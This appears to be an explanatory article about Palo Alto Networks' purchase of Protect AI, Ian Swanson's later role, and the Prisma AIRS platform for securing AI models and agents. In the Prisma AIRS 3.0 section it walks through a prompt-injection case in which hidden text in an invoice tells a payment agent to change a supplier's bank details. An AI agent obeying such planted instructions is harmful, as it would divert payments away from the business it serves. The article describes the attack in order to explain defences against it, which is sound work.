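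He came closer to the subject of loss of control in 2026, when he said that companies must make sure their agents "don't go rogue". He didn't say whether he meant agents that an attacker had taken over, that make mistakes or that pursue their own goals. His testimony and his 2026 interview and article don't discuss alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Some of his measures would help in any of these cases, since an agent without access to the payment system can't easily move money. But a scan for malicious code wouldn't reveal that a model had learned the wrong goal in training, and the G7's list of components wouldn't directly show how freely an agent can act. The group considered an entry for a system's level of autonomy, partly because of agents, but left it out.

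## What has Swanson done since Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI?

On April 28, 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced an agreement to buy Protect AI. The company, based in Santa Clara, California, sells firewalls, cloud security and software for corporate security teams. It expected to close the deal by the end of October but closed it on July 22. Swanson then went to work for Palo Alto Networks, as he had for Oracle after the earlier sale.

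### What Palo Alto Networks paid

Neither the April nor the July press release included a price. Sources familiar with the deal told GeekWire it was worth more than $500 million. Palo Alto Networks' *Form 10-K* (2025) lists the price as $634.5 million, of which $607.4 million was cash.

The other $27.1 million of the price was in share awards. Palo Alto Networks issued $106.5 million of awards to replace those that people held in Protect AI, but only the part they had earned before the sale counts towards the price. The remaining $79.4 million is pay for future work, and Palo Alto Networks spreads that cost over the years in which they earn it. Cash and awards together come to $713.9 million, which may explain why one investment site put the price at $700 million.

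The price was nearly 60% above Protect AI's $400 million valuation in its last funding round. A week after the announcement, Swanson told GeekWire that founders worry too much about valuation in the early days and that a high one "can actually hurt you". For example, it can make a later sale harder, because recent investors lose money if the company sells for less than the valuation they invested at. Protect AI still had $50.5 million in cash, almost half of what it had raised, so it doesn't seem to have sold because it was running out of money.

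### Why the buyer wanted the company

Palo Alto Networks had started selling AI security products in 2024. On the day it announced the purchase, it launched Prisma AIRS, a platform for securing customers' AI applications, agents, models and data, according to a second company release. Anand Oswal, who ran its network security business, said AI brought risks that traditional tools couldn't adequately handle. Protect AI already had products for some of those risks, and buying them was quicker than developing new ones.

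The purchase also suited Palo Alto Networks' strategy of persuading customers to replace separate products from many suppliers with its own integrated platforms. Without it, customers who also needed a model scanner would have had to buy one elsewhere. Protect AI gained a much larger sales force and a parent company with more than 70,000 customers. Swanson gave scale as his reason for joining forces.

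Palo Alto Networks' accounts are only weak evidence that it bought Protect AI mainly for its people. The company assigned just $70 million of the price to Protect AI's technology, which it expected to be useful for five years. It recorded $515.8 million, or 81% of the price, as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify. It attributed this goodwill mainly to the workforce and to the benefits of combining the two companies' products. But it gave much the same explanation for three earlier purchases of security start-ups, in which goodwill ranged from 52% to 83% of the price.

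Protect AI had about 120 employees in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, according to LinkedIn figures that GeekWire cited. Palo Alto Networks expected the founders and all of these employees to join, and Protect AI planned to keep expanding its Seattle office. The press release on the deal's closing gave a new job title only for Swanson.

### Swanson's job

Palo Alto Networks made Swanson vice president of product for Prisma AIRS when it completed the purchase. His title later became vice president of product for AI security. According to his company biography, he leads strategy and product innovation for securing AI applications. The newer title sounds broader, but the change may mean little because Prisma AIRS is the company's main platform for that work.

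The latest dated evidence that he holds the post is from March 23, 2026, when the industry analyst Zeus Kerravala quoted him under that title in SiliconANGLE's *The agentic era* (2026). Kerravala had heard him speak at an analyst briefing. Swanson also writes articles for the company and meets customers' security chiefs, so part of his job is to explain and sell the product. Other people also work on Prisma AIRS and speak for it, so he should not get credit for every feature.

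### How the two sets of products became one

Palo Alto Networks released Prisma AIRS 2.0 on October 28, 2025, just over three months after it took over Protect AI. Swanson (2025) wrote in *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation* that the release completed the "native integration" of Protect AI. This meant customers would get Protect AI's tools as part of Prisma AIRS.

Palo Alto Networks' own main contribution was runtime protection, which it had introduced in about 2024. Protect AI brought model scanning and red teaming. Both now have their own sections of the product:

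- **AI Model Security** looks for malicious code, hidden changes to a model's structure and doubts about where the model came from. It can read more than 20 file formats and recognise more than 25 types of threat. It draws on Protect AI's bug bounty platform, Huntr, which by then had 18,000 members, and on WildFire, Palo Alto Networks' existing service for analysing malware.
- **AI Red Teaming** first studies the system it is going to attack, then runs more than 500 simulated attacks chosen to suit it. Each weakness comes with instructions for fixing it, and the customer can run the attacks again on the repaired version.

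Protect AI had its own runtime product, Layer, and Swanson didn't explain in his post what had become of it.

The merger also changed how customers pay. They can use the credits Palo Alto Networks sells for its software firewalls to buy Prisma AIRS, and switch it on from their existing account. A bank that already has credits no longer needs to find a start-up, check its finances and negotiate a contract before it can scan a model.

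ChannelE2E's *Palo Alto Networks Launches Latest Version of its Prisma AIRS 2.0* quoted two outside analysts, both favourable. Rob Enderle said the industry had neglected quality and security in its pursuit of speed, which made the product "extremely well-timed". Shelly Kramer thought it would give firms that manage security for other companies a new service to sell. Both were commenting on demand for such a product, and neither described testing it, so their comments aren't evidence of how many attacks it stops.

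### From "AI that talks" to "AI that acts"

At the analysts' briefing in March 2026, Swanson described a shift from "AI that talks" to "AI that acts". He said companies were "blind to what AI does", even if they monitored what it said. A filter that reads a chatbot's answers may catch the harmful ones. But if an agent sent a supplier a harmless message while transferring money to the wrong account, a filter that read only the message would miss the transfer.

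Palo Alto Networks launched version 3.0 of Prisma AIRS at about the same time, with agents as its main subject. Patel (2026), in *Securing the AI Enterprise*, set out the new features for the company. Suppose a business has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments, and a criminal sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to change the supplier's bank details. The features would apply roughly as follows:

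1. The platform finds the agent and records which tools, plug-ins and outside connections it uses. The security team may not have known that the agent existed.
2. A scanner examines the agent's code and connections for excessive permissions, known kinds of flaw and places where outside text could slip in instructions. This extends Protect AI's idea of scanning a model before anyone loads it.
3. A group of attacking agents tests how the invoice agent reacts to manipulated documents and attempts to make it misuse its tools.
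4. The agent receives an identity of its own, with limited permissions. It might be allowed to prepare a payment but not to edit bank details, and the company can trace each action back to it.
5. While the agent is working, its requests to use tools pass through a gateway, which checks them against the company's rules. Other checks look for hostile instructions and for tampering with the agent's memory.

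The fourth and fifth steps would help even if the earlier ones missed the hidden text. Patel described these features but did not publish any measurements of how well they work.

Version 2.0 already covered agents, although Patel presented it as security for AI applications and 3.0 as the move to agents. Swanson's post about 2.0 began with agents, and that version could find them, check their permissions and inspect their use of tools while they ran. Version 3.0 added the gateway and the separate identities, and extended coverage to agents in web browsers and on employees' computers.

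Kerravala wrote that Prisma AIRS would rely on Koi, a security company Palo Alto Networks had agreed to buy, to find agents on employees' computers. Patel noted that Koi was still operating independently.

Checking every action also takes time. Kerravala mentioned that a task might involve 50 handoffs between agents. Swanson has suggested a delay of a tenth of a second for AI coding tools. If each handoff check took that long, the task would take five seconds longer. Palo Alto Networks uses small models to detect attacks, and Kerravala wrote that this keeps the delay to milliseconds.

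### Should a company buy all of this from one supplier?

Palo Alto Networks argues that customers should get all their AI security from a single platform. Security Boulevard's *Palo Alto Networks Extends Scope and Reach of AI Capabilities* (2025) linked this argument to the company's general approach to cybersecurity. Swanson had marketed Protect AI similarly, as one company with a full set of products.

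Futurum Group's *Prisma AIRS 3.0* raises doubts about this plan. Futurum is a research firm that does paid work for technology companies, and according to a notice on the article, a language model wrote it and no editor reviewed it. Its arguments should therefore be judged only on their merits, and two of them are sound.

The first is that Prisma AIRS might work well only for customers who use Palo Alto Networks' other products. Large companies run agents on services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which each have their own security tools. The article cites a Futurum survey of 1,008 security decision-makers from the second half of 2025, in which 43.0% of organisations planned to add security suppliers and 34.6% planned to use fewer. Those figures cover security suppliers in general, so they don't show what buyers want for AI, but they suggest that many aren't ready to rely on one company.

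The article also points out that no product can decide what a customer's agents should be allowed to do. The gateway in the invoice example blocks a change of bank details only if somebody has written a rule against it. A company that hasn't made those decisions will get little from any vendor's software.

Patel argues that companies that prefer separate products get too little coverage from each one. A model scanner can't control what an agent does later, and a tool that blocks hostile messages can't manage the agent's permissions. Eric Moore of Leidos, a US government technology contractor and early Protect AI customer, welcomed the chance to rely on "a single vendor", especially for regulated industries and national security. In his post, Swanson described the built-in tools from cloud providers and model makers as a basic starting point that misses more advanced threats. The company also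 says that version 3.0 can assess agents on 12 cloud and business software platforms, which partly addresses the worry that it works only with the company's own products.

Patel's argument shows that a company needs several kinds of protection, but not that they must all come from one supplier. A shared platform has a practical advantage, since red teaming results can feed straight into the rules that protect the system in use. But a customer with a single supplier gives up the second opinion that Hugging Face's users get from its several scanners, and may find it expensive to leave if prices rise.

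### The product by late 2026

Palo Alto Networks kept buying companies to fill out its AI business. On April 30, 2026, five weeks after the launch of version 3.0, Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced a plan to buy Portkey, whose gateway for AI agents already handled trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) a month. A banner on the company's home page, which also links to an article from September 2026, advertises a Prisma AIRS gateway as generally available. In the same month, the company expanded its work with the chipmaker NVIDIA on controls for agents' activity, network traffic and identity (Pogorelec, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks and NVIDIA want tighter control over AI agents*).

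In November, Palo Alto Networks expanded beyond security by agreeing to buy Applied Compute for $4.5 billion in shares. Applied Compute helps companies train and run open-weight models, whose trained files anyone can download. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* that the chief executive, Nikesh Arora, thought this market could rapidly outgrow the company's opportunities in cybersecurity. The head of Applied Compute is due to become co-chief AI officer when the deal closes.

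Alspach also reported that demand for AI security had helped the company beat expectations for the quarter. Its revenue was $3.44 billion, 39% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026). That total covers everything the company sells, including firewalls, so it doesn't show how much Prisma AIRS earns. The investment research firm Zacks wrote that Prisma AIRS had built an "eight-figure sales pipeline" within weeks of its launch in 2025, which means at least $10 million in possible deals, some of which may never have become sales.
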